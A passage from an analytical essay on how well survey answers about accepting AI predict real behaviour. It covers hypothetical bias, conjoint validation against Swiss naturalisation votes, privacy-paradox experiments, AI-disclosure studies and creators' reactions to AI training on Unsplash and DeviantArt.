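Meta's forum had less of this fault, because participants could oppose every use of past conversations, and a few did. Its organisers also invited competing experts and had an advisory committee vet the briefing materials. For the 2025 forum on agents, outside groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology took part in the vetting. These measures protect the debate on each proposal, but they do not affect which proposals a sponsor leaves out.

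Hewitt and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that the briefings did not distort the results. They had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six AI models, either about proposals from earlier deliberative polls, including Meta's, or about travel. The conversations about the proposals, which averaged about ten minutes, tended to move opinion in the same direction as the original polls, while those about travel did not. If Meta's briefings had pushed participants towards unusual conclusions, models from several rival companies probably would not have pushed people the same way. But the models may share the experts' assumptions or have learned from published accounts of the forum. The conversations also left people's views slightly more spread out, whereas the deliberative polls had brought them closer together, so hearing arguments from an AI does not seem to replace hearing them from other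 people.

How a sponsor uses the results also matters. In April 2024, Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* said the company's teams were reviewing the findings to help with future plans. After outside feedback, Meta promised to disclose more about how it used them, Stanford arranged calls to update past participants, and independent researchers began to evaluate the data. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* now credits the forum with guiding features such as user notifications. It also cites an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use past conversations as long as users are aware of it, and says this informed the company's approach to chatbot memory.

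Three quarters of Americans favoured that proposal after deliberation, though one in seven opposed it. The condition that won most of them over, that users be informed, was one of the easiest for Meta to meet. In October 2025, Meta (2025) announced that it would start using people's interactions with its AI to personalise the content and advertisements they see, while excluding subjects such as health and religion from advertising. Meta informed users, as most participants had wanted, but the 2023 proposals on past conversations did not cover advertising.

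## How well hypothetical answers predict real choices

Participants in Meta's forum could favour letting a chatbot use people's old conversations without sharing any of their own. Economists have compared hypothetical answers like these with real behaviour since the 1970s, mostly for goods such as strawberries, hunting permits and clean water.

### The size of hypothetical bias

Economists usually measure hypothetical bias, the gap between imagined and real choices, by asking people how much they would pay for something and dividing the average answer by the average amount people actually pay. A ratio of 1 means no bias, and a ratio of 2 means people said they would pay twice as much as they did.

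In 2001, List and Gallet pooled 29 experimental studies and concluded that people overstate their valuations by a factor of about 3 on average. Four years later, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, Murphy, Allen and colleagues applied stricter rules, keeping only studies that measured willingness to pay in currency and used the same method for hypothetical and real payments. In the remaining 83 comparisons from 28 studies, the average ratio of hypothetical to real values was 2.60, but the median was only 1.35.

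A few extreme results account for the difference. The ten highest ratios averaged 10.3 and the other 73 averaged 1.54:

(10 × 10.3 + 73 × 1.54) / 83 ≈ 2.6

Suppose a subscriber says she would pay $3 more a month for her AI service so that photographers get paid. At the median ratio she would actually pay about $2.20, and at the average ratio about $1.15. The median is the better guess for a typical question, but Murphy and colleagues found no pattern in the extreme cases, so a pollster cannot tell in advance which questions will produce them.

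In *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (2020), Atozou, Tamini and colleagues collected far more data and found a similar gap between the average and the median. They also separated out studies that tried to correct the bias, for example by warning respondents that people tend to overstate or by asking them how certain they were of their answers.

| Ratio of stated to real payment | Comparisons | Average | Median |
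|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | 83 | 2.60 | 1.35 |
| Atozou and colleagues, all studies | 462 | 2.11 | 1.41 |
| Atozou and colleagues, no correction | 291 | 2.52 | 1.58 |
| Atozou and colleagues, with correction | 171 | 1.42 | 1.08 |

Studies that used a correction may have differed in other ways too. However, nine of the studies that Murphy and colleagues examined tested the same question with and without a correction, and the correction reduced the average ratio in all nine.

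The bias seems to grow with the sum. In the simplest model that Murphy and colleagues fitted, a stated $7.18 corresponds to a real payment of $3.89, and a stated $26.55 to $10.24. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) reports a smaller average overstatement of 21% for consumer goods, but it was larger for expensive products.

Researchers disagree about which question format produces the least bias. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose between options than when they named a price, and Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, also found that choice experiments reduced it. For consumer goods, however, Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods, mainly conjoint experiments, overstated real payments by about 10 percentage points more than direct questions did. The £40 that Horvath and colleagues' respondents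 seemed to put on a right of appeal was also estimated indirectly, so it may be too high.

All these ratios describe amounts of money. Nobody can correct a poll by dividing 67% support by 1.35.

### When people have reason to answer truthfully

In *Incentive and Information Properties of Preference Questions*, Carson and Groves (2010) object that the term "hypothetical bias" does not distinguish between consequential and inconsequential questions. A question is consequential if the respondent believes her answer might influence a decision and cares how that decision turns out. She then has a reason to give the answer that serves her best, whether or not it is true. If a question is inconsequential, every answer leaves her equally well off, so economic theory does not predict what she will say. Carson and Groves consider many experiments on hypothetical bias irrelevant to real surveys because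 those experiments used inconsequential questions.

Answering truthfully is a respondent's best strategy under fairly narrow conditions. Suppose a town asks residents whether it should improve the water supply at a cost of $250 each. Everyone must pay if the project goes ahead, there is no alternative plan, and the answers will not affect any other decision. Saying yes can only make the project more likely at that price, so a resident should say yes if she thinks it is worth $250 and no if she doesn't. Carson and Groves cite a Rhode Island case that came close to these conditions. In a survey intended to inform policy on a water supply issue, 48% were in favour at a price of $250, and 46% voted for it in a later binding referendum. Carson, Groves and List (2014) report in *Consequentiality* that a field experiment with votes on a public good also fitted the theory.

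Other arrangements give respondents a reason to misstate their preferences. If payment is voluntary, a respondent can say yes to make a new product more likely and decide later whether to buy it. If the product already exists, she may pretend the price is too high in the hope of a discount. With three or more options, she may choose her second favorite to prevent her least favorite from winning.

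Many respondents probably thought their answers to the AI Policy Institute's poll on regulation could affect policy, since the poll's purpose is to inform policymakers. But the poll did not say what safety standards would cost, and it covered three policies: standards, a ban and no regulation. A voter who likes standards best and prefers no regulation to a ban might still choose the ban over no regulation, to push politicians towards standards. She would accept more powerful AI with or without rules, but her answers would suggest that she accepts it only with rules. Some of the 49% to 57% of voters who seemed to accept such AI only with rules may have answered strategically in this way, though most people probably answer polls with less calculation.

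The incentive to bargain is stronger when people are selling something of their own. For example, a company might ask Ana for the lowest monthly payment she would accept to let it train AI on her private messages. If she thinks her answer will have no effect, she has no reason to work out an accurate figure, but if she thinks the company will use the answers to set its payments, she has a reason to name more than her true minimum. Someone who would share her messages for nothing has the same reason to say "only if you pay me". Answers to the ALCS survey of writers could have had a real effect, because ALCS wanted views on licences it might run. Its figures for payment may therefore include writers who would have accepted less than they demanded.

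Experimenters can remove this incentive by drawing the price at random, a procedure called the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method. Ana writes down her minimum, say $40, before the draw. If the price drawn is $40 or more, she sells at that price, and otherwise she keeps her messages private. Writing $60 would not raise the price, but she would miss a sale she wanted if the draw were $50. If she wrote $20, she might have to sell for $30.

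Respondents must also believe the offer. In an earlier version of the theory, published in the Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference* (2000), Carson, Groves and Machina argue that people who find a premise implausible substitute their own expectations. For example, they would discount a promise that a programme to reduce some risk will be 100% successful. Likewise, a voter who doubts that anyone can guarantee an "off switch" for the most powerful AI may agree that there should be one but be no more willing to accept the AI.

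### A comparison with Swiss votes

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet briefly describing each applicant and accepted or rejected each one by secret ballot. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, realised that these votes resembled a survey experiment with real consequences.

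In 2014, the researchers recruited 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities and showed them profiles of imaginary applicants. The profiles varied in the seven characteristics the leaflets had described: sex, country of origin, age, years in Switzerland, education, language skills and integration. For the comparison, the researchers used respondents aged 30 or over who said they had voted in the referendums.

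Each respondent completed ten tasks in one of five formats. In the vignette formats, a short paragraph described each applicant, much as the leaflets had. In the conjoint formats, a table listed the same facts. Respondents saw applicants either singly or in pairs and could accept or reject each one, except in the fifth format, where they had to choose one of two. The researchers also gave this forced choice to students and staff at a university in Zurich. For each format, they compared 21 effects, such as the effect of coming from Turkey instead of the Netherlands, with the same effects in the real votes:

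| Format | Average gap, in percentage points | Largest gap | Respondents who accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired conjoint | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Paired vignette | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| Paired conjoint, forced choice | 4 | 21 | not possible |
| Single vignette | 4 | 17 | 72% |
| Single conjoint | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| Forced choice, university sample | 7 | 28 | not possible |

The average gaps make every format look good, because most characteristics hardly affected the real votes and a survey could match them by showing no effects. Origin is a harder test because it strongly affected the votes. In the referendums, applicants from Turkey and Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The paired conjoint reproduced this penalty almost exactly, even though respondents might have wanted to hide their prejudice. The single vignette, which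 looked most like the real leaflet, showed no clear effect of origin.

Hainmueller and colleagues think that seeing applicants in pairs made respondents pay more attention. When respondents accept everyone without reading, each characteristic looks less important than it is, and more respondents did this when applicants appeared one at a time. Respondents were randomly assigned to a format, so the difference between 56% and 72% cannot come from differences in opinion about immigrants.

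The surveys were much worse at predicting how many applicants would succeed. The paired conjoint identified the right reasons for rejection, but it implied that voters would reject only 21% of applicants, when they had rejected 37% of the real ones.

If people overstate acceptance without a condition (*p*) and with it (*q*) by the same amount, the error cancels out of the minimum share of switchers, *q* − *p*. The maximum depends on *p* and *q* themselves, so it is less reliable, as is any headline figure for how many people would accept AI under some condition. The Swiss study also supports using paired comparisons to find out which conditions matter. However, Lundgren and Tallberg used the forced version, which was less accurate in that study, where it exaggerated the advantage of being born in Switzerland by 21 points.

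Survey answers that matched real votes may not match other real choices. The surveys came more than ten years after the votes, which makes the match more impressive, but ticking a box for an imaginary applicant is very similar to ticking one for a real applicant, and neither requires the voter to give anything up. Someone who stops using a useful chatbot because its maker did not pay photographers does give something up. Möller and Petzold note in *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?* that studies comparing vignette answers with observed actions have produced very mixed results.

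### Why people ask for more than they would pay

People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get or keep it. One reason is that income limits what a person can pay but not what she can ask for. Another is the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more once it is theirs. People may also resent having to buy what they regard as theirs by right, and protest by offering little or nothing.

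For most goods, people often ask about twice as much to sell as they would pay to buy, but the gap can be much larger for privacy. Winegar and Sunstein (2019), in *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?*, surveyed 2,416 Americans and found that the median person would pay $5 a month to keep personal data private but would demand $80 a month to allow access to it, 16 times as much. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013), in *What Is Privacy Worth?*, also found in a field experiment that the value people put on privacy depended heavily on whether they were asked to pay to protect it or to accept money to give it up.

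Suppose access to one person's data is worth $20 a month to a company. If the company needs permission, the median person asks for $80, so there is no deal. If the company has access by default and users can pay to stop it, the median person offers $5, which is too little to make the company give up $20. The default therefore determines whether the data stay private, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

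Pollsters who ask what payment people would require therefore assume the first rule, as did the researchers who surveyed Australian authors. If the pollsters who asked about data centres had instead asked what residents would pay to keep one away, the median would almost certainly have been far below $10,000. The higher figure is the relevant one if a developer needs residents' agreement, though neither is the true value of a quiet neighbourhood.

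People who name high hypothetical prices may mean them. List and Gallet found more hypothetical bias in what people would accept than in what they would pay, but Murphy and colleagues traced this result to two extreme values from a single study. Penn and Hu (2021), in *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept*, reviewed 86 comparisons and found that most showed no bias or less than is usual for payments. In their own field experiment, people asked about as much for a container of honey when the sale was imaginary as when it was real. But honey is easy to replace, and *From Hypothetical to Real* (2025), a study of pawn shop deals, found that sellers' hypothetical prices were too high, with a larger gap for personal possessions than for things they had bought or found. Sellers' first prices in a pawn shop may also be opening bids. Still, private messages and a photographer's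 own pictures seem closer to personal possessions.

### Features that affect how well a stated condition predicts behaviour

A stated condition is more likely to predict behaviour when:

- respondents compare two options side by side and can reject both
- they are the people who will face the real choice
- acting on the answer takes little more money or effort than giving it
- the question states a believable cost that everyone would have to pay

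It is less likely to do so when:

- respondents could get better terms by exaggerating, as sellers of data can
- the sum is large, or the product is one they have never used
- they can support the condition now and decide later whether to pay for it
- they doubt that anyone would keep the promise

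## Experiments on data and AI with real stakes

Few people know what their chat history is worth or what a company might do with it, and surveys about personal data have often predicted behaviour badly. People who say they care a great deal about privacy will hand over personal details for a small discount, a mismatch that researchers call the privacy paradox. Cofone's *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* cites an early study in which nearly 90% of respondents were highly concerned about privacy and almost 90% agreed to give their full name and address in exchange for a loyalty card, so at least about three quarters must have done both.

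If the paradox extends to AI, many people who say they would accept AI only under a certain condition may accept it even if that condition is not met. Experiments with money, data or time at stake suggest that whether they do depends on the condition.

### Payment

*The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment built into the rollout of digital wallets to thousands of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A small incentive sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy. The order in which the wallets appeared also affected which one students adopted, often against their stated privacy preferences. The researchers randomized the order, so differences between students cannot explain its effect.

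Some of these students look like switchers on payment who needed only a very small reward. But they gave up their friends' privacy for a reward of their own, so the result may show more about how people treat other people's data than their own. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a review of economic experiments published mainly since 2020, reports that Friehe and colleagues found people less willing to sell their data once they knew the sale would compromise others' privacy.

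Alizadeh and Gilardi (2025), in *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data*, offered to buy people's data in two experiments, each with 1,250 American users of X. In the first, a control group could donate an archive of their X data to university researchers. The others could sell it, either to a single buyer or on a marketplace with at least 25 buyers, under a version of the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure. Prices came from a lower or a higher range, between $0.25 and $1.75 overall. Offering money raised the share willing to hand over their data by 12 to 25 percentage points, depending on the offer, so at least that many would do it only if paid. The higher price range did not raise the share more than the lower one.

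In the second experiment, the buyers were either university researchers or small and medium-sized companies. Some participants could also use a tool that removed sensitive data before anything left their computer. Neither the buyer nor the tool made a significant difference, which is surprising because so many people tell pollsters they want privacy protection. The buyer may still matter, though. Participants were 5.5 points more willing to sell to researchers, with a margin of error of about 6 points, so the true difference could be anything from zero to almost 12. Alizadeh and Gilardi told participants that the companies were not big technology firms, which may have excluded the buyers people mistrust most.

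About 64% of participants named a price within the suggested range. These prices were far below the $80 a month that Winegar and Sunstein's median respondent demanded, but each buyer would pay separately, so someone who asked for 50 cents on a marketplace with 25 buyers could hope to earn $12.50. Many posts on X are also public anyway. The stakes were only partly real, because participants never had to download the archive and upload it again, and they learned afterwards that nobody would collect their data. Data donation projects usually lose many participants along the way, so some of these willing sellers would probably have dropped out too.

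### Knowing the risk of a leak

People may avoid an AI service because they dislike the thought of a data leak, or because they cannot tell how likely one is. Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, designed an experiment with 610 online participants to separate these two reasons. On a simulated shopping platform, each participant could take a standard basket of products worth 20 coins, or give an AI system some personal data and get a personalised basket worth 35. Fifty coins were worth a dollar. Shared data might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm, which would then charge the participant 30 coins more in the next stage.

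Half of the participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%. The other half knew only that it was between 10% and 50%. The researchers also needed to know how people would respond to the same financial risk without a threat to their privacy, so in one version nothing leaked and a lottery decided who paid the extra 30 coins. The table shows how many chose the personalised basket:

| What could go wrong | Chance known to be 30% | Chance between 10% and 50% |
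|---|---|---|
| A lottery adds a surcharge, with no leak | about 50% | 56% |
| Data on the person's preferences leak | about 50% | 42% |
| Age, gender and income range leak | about 50% | 34% |

The threat of a leak put many people off the AI when they did not know the risk, but made no difference when they did. Using the AI never lowered their expected earnings, because even at the worst possible odds, a 50% chance of losing 30 coins exactly cancelled the 15 coins they gained from personalisation. People who faced the lottery were no more cautious when the odds were vague, so the combination of a possible leak and an unknown risk deterred people, rather than unknown odds alone.

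The bottom row implies that at least 16% of people would let the AI use their demographic data only if they knew how likely a leak was. With about 100 people in each group, the margin of error on that figure is around 14 points, so the true minimum could be very small.

Participants then bid for a privacy label that would remove the risk in a second round. They could bid up to 30 coins, but the personalised basket was worth only 15 more than the standard one, so nobody could profit from bidding above 15. People who had used the AI bid 17.7 coins on average, and those who had not used it bid 13.6. Erlei and colleagues interpret the high bids as a sign of strong demand for certainty about privacy, but the evidence is weak. The AI users' average bid was only about five cents too high, and random bids would have averaged 15 coins, the middle of the permitted range. Participants in the lottery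 version, who faced no risk of a leak, bid about as much to avoid a surcharge.

Participants' later bids are better evidence of concern about privacy. Participants who learned that their data had leaked raised their bids by about 3 coins, while those who had lost the lottery hardly changed theirs, even though both groups had lost the same amount of money.

### Consenting without reading

Telling people about a risk helps only if they read the information. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other rejects the split. Some participants could choose whether their decisions would train an AI system, and could read about how the system would use them. Most opted in, and most did not read the information. In a second experiment, people spent about as long on a detailed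 notice as on a brief one.

Earlier experiments suggest that people care what an AI learns from them. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported five studies in which people played differently when they knew that they were training AI. Each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, who played for $1 to $6, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news article from WashU, the researchers' university in St. Louis. Those who thought they were training an AI were more likely to insist on a fair share, even when this cost them money.

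In the 2026 study, the people who read the details also rejected more unfair offers, while those who opted in without reading played like people who had never heard about the training. Reading may have made people think about what they were teaching the AI, or people who care about fairness may be more likely to read. Either way, a company that counted only the clicks on "agree" would miss that they came from two groups who behaved differently.

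### Labels on AI-written text

In the Swiss survey, 90% of respondents wanted AI systems always to identify themselves. But readers may think less of a text labeled as AI-written, so meeting this condition could lower acceptance.

In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) tested how disclosing the use of AI in news affects readers' trust and subscriptions. Forty people read short news articles that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written. The first four articles each person read carried no disclosure. Later articles carried either a single line about the use of AI or a detailed notice that described the AI's tasks, confirmed that a human had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. Trust and subscriptions were about the same with the single line as with no disclosure. The detailed notice lowered both, although about two thirds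 of participants said they preferred detailed notices.

Suppose a reader would subscribe to a newspaper if she knew nothing about its use of AI, but not after reading a detailed notice about it. Her behaviour makes her a reverse switcher, even if she has told a pollster that she would accept AI-written news only with full disclosure. Her answer and her behaviour can be consistent, because she may want the details so that she can refuse. Reverse switching may therefore be more common when the condition is disclosure than when it is payment.

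The stakes for these readers were low. The newspaper was fictional, and they had unlimited tokens for checking an article's source, although they thought the tokens were limited. The stakes were higher in a field experiment that Irlenbusch reviews. Xu and colleagues found that drivers' response rates on a large truck-sharing platform fell by 11% when a voice chatbot identified itself as AI at the start of the conversation.

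Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, compared what readers say about a labelled text with what they will pay for it. They gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. GPT-4 had written it in the style of the author Jason Brown. The researchers told half of the participants this and let the other half believe that Brown was the author. They then asked how much of a 50-cent bonus participants would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes they would spend transcribing text for it. A random draw then set the real price.

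Readers who thought an AI had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower, and found it less authentic in particular. But they offered almost as much money and work for the ending. Average bids were about 18 cents and differed by 0.2 cents between the two groups, while the work offered differed by a few seconds. Both groups also spent about the same time reading. Afterwards, 37% of participants said they would pay more for a story by a human, and almost two thirds of them cited human writers' livelihoods as a reason. Yet even among the 37%, people who believed an AI had written the story offered no less than people who believed Brown had.

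The gap between ratings and payment is less striking than it looks because ratings and bids were only loosely related. A rating one standard deviation higher went with a bid 4.8 cents higher, so a drop of 0.28 standard deviations should have lowered bids by only about 1.3 cents, which the experiment was too small to detect. Participants also bid partway through a story, when many wanted to know how it ended. Seeing "written by AI" on a cover may still deter shoppers from starting a book.

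Other incentivised experiments in Irlenbusch's review had mixed results. Friedrichsen and colleagues found that listeners valued AI-generated music as much as human music until they learned its origin, when their willingness to pay fell sharply. In art auctions, Lane and colleagues found that people bid nearly the same on average for human and AI work. But people who liked technology paid extra for AI art when they knew its origin, while people hostile to AI favoured human work, and these preferences largely cancelled out. Such a split cannot explain Abel and Johnson's result, since hardly any of their participants said they would pay more for AI writing.

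### Control

Of these conditions, control has the clearest effect on whether people use an algorithm. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three experiments that paid participants more for accurate forecasts. In the first, 288 people at a university laboratory estimated how 20 real high-school students had ranked in a standardised maths test, for a bonus of up to $5. They could rely on a statistical model, whose estimates they knew were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

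One group had to choose between using the model's estimates unchanged and using only their own. In two other groups, people who chose the model could change its estimates, either by adjusting each one by up to 10 percentiles or by overruling any 10 of the 20. People were considerably more likely to use the model when they could change its estimates, and their forecasts were better as a result. Human adjustments often make such forecasts worse, but here the limits kept people from making the forecasts much worse, and people relied on a good model that they would otherwise have rejected.

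In the second experiment, how much participants could change the forecasts made surprisingly little difference. They seemed to want some control but did not insist on more, rather like Horvath and colleagues' respondents, who did not want officials to make most of the decisions on parking permits. In the third experiment, people who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the algorithm was better than they were.

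Because it takes so little to satisfy this condition, a company could abuse it by offering a setting that changes almost nothing and still win users over. Irlenbusch raises a similar worry about a field experiment by Godinho de Matos and Adjerid, in which people allowed more use of their data after seeing consent screens that gave them more information and control. They may have understood the consequences better, or the screens may merely have reassured them.

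Later experiments confirm that people are reluctant to give up control. According to Irlenbusch, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf found that showing people how well an AI performs makes them rely on it more but rarely removes their wish to decide for themselves. In another study, Ivanova-Stenzel found that people underused human agents as well as AI ones, even when the agents clearly outperformed them. In an earlier supplementary study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people also preferred another participant's forecasts if they could modify them. So when respondents say they would accept AI only if people stay in control, some may be expressing a general dislike of handing over decisions.

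The benefit to accuracy has been less consistent. Bianchi and Brière found that automated investment advice works best when investors are free to ignore it, because that freedom keeps them engaged. But Kim and colleagues found that managers who overrode an algorithm's recommendations to pursue other aims lost some of its advantage. When Awuah and colleagues tested AI for screening teachers in Ghana, full automation did better than AI assistance, because the human evaluators ignored the AI's recommendations. Human intervention helped when people knew something the algorithm did not. Wang and colleagues found that people improved loan evaluations by correcting bad recommendations, especially when they had a lot of information. The limits on adjustment in the 2016 experiments may therefore have mattered as much as the freedom to adjust.

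### Uncertainty as an explanation of the privacy paradox

Cofone argues that people who give their data away do value privacy, but rarely know what a company will collect, who will receive it or what harm might follow. A vague future harm then weighs little against a definite nuisance now, such as reading a privacy policy. Many economists have instead argued that people know they would be better off protecting their data, but cannot resist an immediate reward.

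The two explanations predict different behaviour when people can plan ahead. Someone who knows that she gives in to temptation will want to commit herself early, as a dieter keeps no cake in the house. Someone who is uncertain will want to wait until she knows more. Cofone tested this with 357 Americans, who could have a $7 Starbucks voucher if a promotional website published their name and favourite drink, or a $5 voucher without publication. They could choose at once or a week later, after an email with more details about the website. All the vouchers arrived at the same time, whenever people chose. For one group, waiting reduced the value of both vouchers by $1, and for another, choosing at once did:

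| Group | Chose privacy at once | Chose publication at once | Waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 25% | 53% | 22% |
| Waiting costs $1 | 20% | 65% | 14% |
| Choosing at once costs $1 | 10% | 29% | 61% |

Charging people to choose immediately raised the share who waited by 39 percentage points, while charging them to wait lowered it by only 7. Cofone concludes that people valued flexibility more than commitment, and therefore that uncertainty was the main influence on their choices.

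This conclusion is stronger than the data support. Only 22% waited when it was free, so a charge could lower that share by at most 22 points, while it could rise by as much as 78. In the last group, waiting also earned a more valuable voucher, so anyone who only wanted the most valuable voucher would have waited. The group that faced no charge offers a more direct test. Nearly four in five people in that group did not wait for more information, even though it was free.

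Cofone suggests that some of them wanted to get the decision over with. The last group supports this, because 29% took the $6 voucher with publication at once when answering an email would have got them $7 on the same terms. They gained no privacy, information or time by doing so. If so many people will give up a dollar through impatience or inattention, little can be concluded from the 14% (17 people) who paid to wait and the 10% (12 people) who paid to commit to privacy early.

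The experiment is better evidence that concern about privacy is sincere. When there was no charge, a quarter of participants immediately gave up $2 to keep their name and favourite drink off a website, even though a favourite drink is about as harmless as personal data can be. Participants in Erlei and colleagues' study also gave up money to avoid a leak.

The other experiments support Cofone's explanation only in part. When Alizadeh and Gilardi's participants chose from a list of reasons for refusing to sell, they most often chose concern about who would use their data. But the tool that removed sensitive data made no difference, although it should have made the sale less risky. Athey and colleagues found that giving MIT students more information about privacy trade-offs did not stop them from acting against their stated preferences. This counts against Cofone's recommendation of greater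 transparency, although people who are told about a trade-off may still be unsure how likely any harm is.

Erlei and colleagues' results seem to contradict the theory. If people discount vague harms, they should share more data when the risk is unknown, but these participants shared less. The difference may depend on whether people notice the uncertainty. The researchers told participants about the possible leak and its cost, and let them continue only if they answered four comprehension questions correctly. Someone who signs up for an app may never think about a leak. Uncertainty could therefore deter people who are aware of a risk without affecting those who never consider it.

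Uncertainty about harm cannot explain why many of Abel and Johnson's readers claimed a preference for human writing that did not show in their bids, because their privacy was not at risk. Some people may be poor at predicting what they would pay, or at putting a price on what they value. Irlenbusch cites a study by Lee and Weber in which many people had stable privacy preferences when they made simple choices, but struggled to express them consistently in amounts of money.

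The legal scholar Daniel Solove, whom Cofone also discusses, doubts that there is a paradox. He argues that researchers confuse general attitudes with decisions in a particular context. A student who shares an email address in one situation has not revealed how much she values privacy in general, just as someone who skips a vote may still value democracy. The objection is fair for the loyalty-card study, which compared a broad concern with a single transaction. It is weaker for Abel and Johnson, who asked about the same story that participants had just bid on.

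If people seldom read about risks and do not always act on what they learn, protection that requires no effort may matter more than information. Brandimarte, Gutmann and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Concerns and Willingness to Adopt AI Products*, asked 1,734 people in the US and Europe whether they would use an imaginary AI app that reads users' emails to help them write. More detail about the privacy risks made no significant difference. Storing the data in the European Union, where the law protects it more strictly, raised willingness to use the app by 8 to 11 points compared with storing it in Hong Kong, though some respondents may have reacted more to the place than to its laws. Whether the app was on by default made no difference either, although at MIT the order of the options alone had changed what students adopted. Switching off an imaginary app takes no effort, so a survey like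 this can easily miss the effect of small obstacles.

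## What creators and users did when AI training reached them

In practice, objecting to AI training usually takes effort or means giving something up. A photographer who stops uploading pictures loses viewers, and a user who wants to opt out has to find the right form. People's actions in real cases are therefore harder to dismiss than survey answers, but companies have rarely offered them the choice that pollsters describe. Many creators learned about AI training only after a company had taken their work, and the largest payment to authors so far was for copying that nobody could undo.

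### Photographers on Unsplash

Unsplash is a website where photographers share pictures that anyone can use for free. In summer 2020, it released a dataset of 25,000 pictures for training AI, including commercial systems, without paying the photographers or letting them opt out. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compared photographers whose pictures were in the dataset with those whose pictures were not.

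The researchers compared how each group's behaviour changed, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose photographers outside the dataset went from ten uploads a month to eight, while those in it went from ten to five. Without the dataset, both groups would presumably have fallen to eight, so its effect is the drop from eight to five, or about 38%.

The real effect on uploads was also about 38%. The method assumes that the two groups would have kept behaving alike if Unsplash had released nothing. *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, from Esade, a university where one of the researchers works, reports that they had behaved similarly before the release, which supports this assumption. If photographers outside the dataset also held pictures back, fearing that Unsplash would use theirs next, the true effect was larger.

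The dataset raised the share of photographers who left Unsplash by less than one percentage point. Esade describes photographers affected by it as "significantly more likely to leave Unsplash entirely", which is correct in the statistical sense, but most people who reacted kept their accounts and uploaded less. The 38% figure also does not measure how many people objected. A minority may have stopped uploading while the rest carried on as before, or nearly everyone may have cut back a little.

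Professionals reacted more strongly than amateurs, and photographers with more pictures in the dataset reacted more strongly than those with fewer. The drop also grew after August 2022, when the image generator Stable Diffusion came out. Unsplash had not changed the dataset, but photographers could now see what a company might do with it.

These photographers were also three times as likely as others to join Unsplash+, a paid service that does not allow AI training on its pictures. They were already giving their work away, so they might have been expected to mind AI training less than most. It is hard to tell whether the effect is large without knowing how many joined, and some may have joined for the money rather than the protection.

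The dataset had no significant effect on how much the photographers posted on Instagram, so they do not seem to have given up photography or moved their pictures there. But the researchers did not ask them for their reasons. Unsplash had neither paid them nor asked their permission, so a photographer who cared only about money could have reacted the same way as one who cared only about permission.

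### Artists on DeviantArt

On 11 November 2022, the online art platform DeviantArt launched an image generator called DreamUp and made every artwork on the site available for AI training by default, though artists could opt out from the start. Many artists objected, and two days later DeviantArt announced that it had reversed the default, so that their work would stay out unless they opted in.

*Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) compared digital artists with people who make jewellery, dolls and woodwork by hand. After the launch, digital artists who did not use AI posted 21% fewer works a month than they would have if they had followed the craft artists' trend. Posting less could cost them income, since companies recruit on DeviantArt and its best-known artists can earn tens of thousands of dollars a month.

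Lin also tracked 1,467 artists who posted on both DeviantArt and Instagram. The digital artists among them did not post less on Instagram, which suggests that they were making as much art as before but keeping some of it off DeviantArt. If AI had discouraged them from making art, they would probably have posted less on both sites. They did not seem to hold back their best work in particular, because the pictures they posted on both sites had always attracted more likes on Instagram than those they posted only there, and the gap did not change after the launch.

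The 21% partly reflects fear of competition as well as missing consent. DeviantArt had opted in the craft artists' work too, so both groups had the same complaint about permission. The main difference is that an image generator can compete more easily with a digital painting than with a wooden doll. The total withdrawal was probably larger than 21%, because the comparison removes any drop the two groups shared, and Lin included only artists who had remained active, which leaves out anyone who closed an account in protest.

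Lin's data run to December 2023, and the drop is an average over more than a year, so the original default, which lasted two days, cannot account for it. DeviantArt's quick reversal should have satisfied artists who only wanted a right to refuse. In January 2023, artists sued DeviantArt and two AI companies. Artists also published less on LOFTER, another art platform, after it introduced an image generator in March 2023. An early version of *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* (Ghose, Huang and Fu, 2026), cited by Lin, found that artists there published 40% to 50% fewer works and that the drop persisted after LOFTER removed the generator.

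Surveys that compare a practice with and without a condition don't account for when a company meets the condition. These artists seem to have stayed wary after the platforms backed down, perhaps because they doubted that the new policy would last or assumed that it came too late for work they had already posted. A company that asks first may therefore get more cooperation than one that offers the same terms after a protest.

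### An offer to HarperCollins authors

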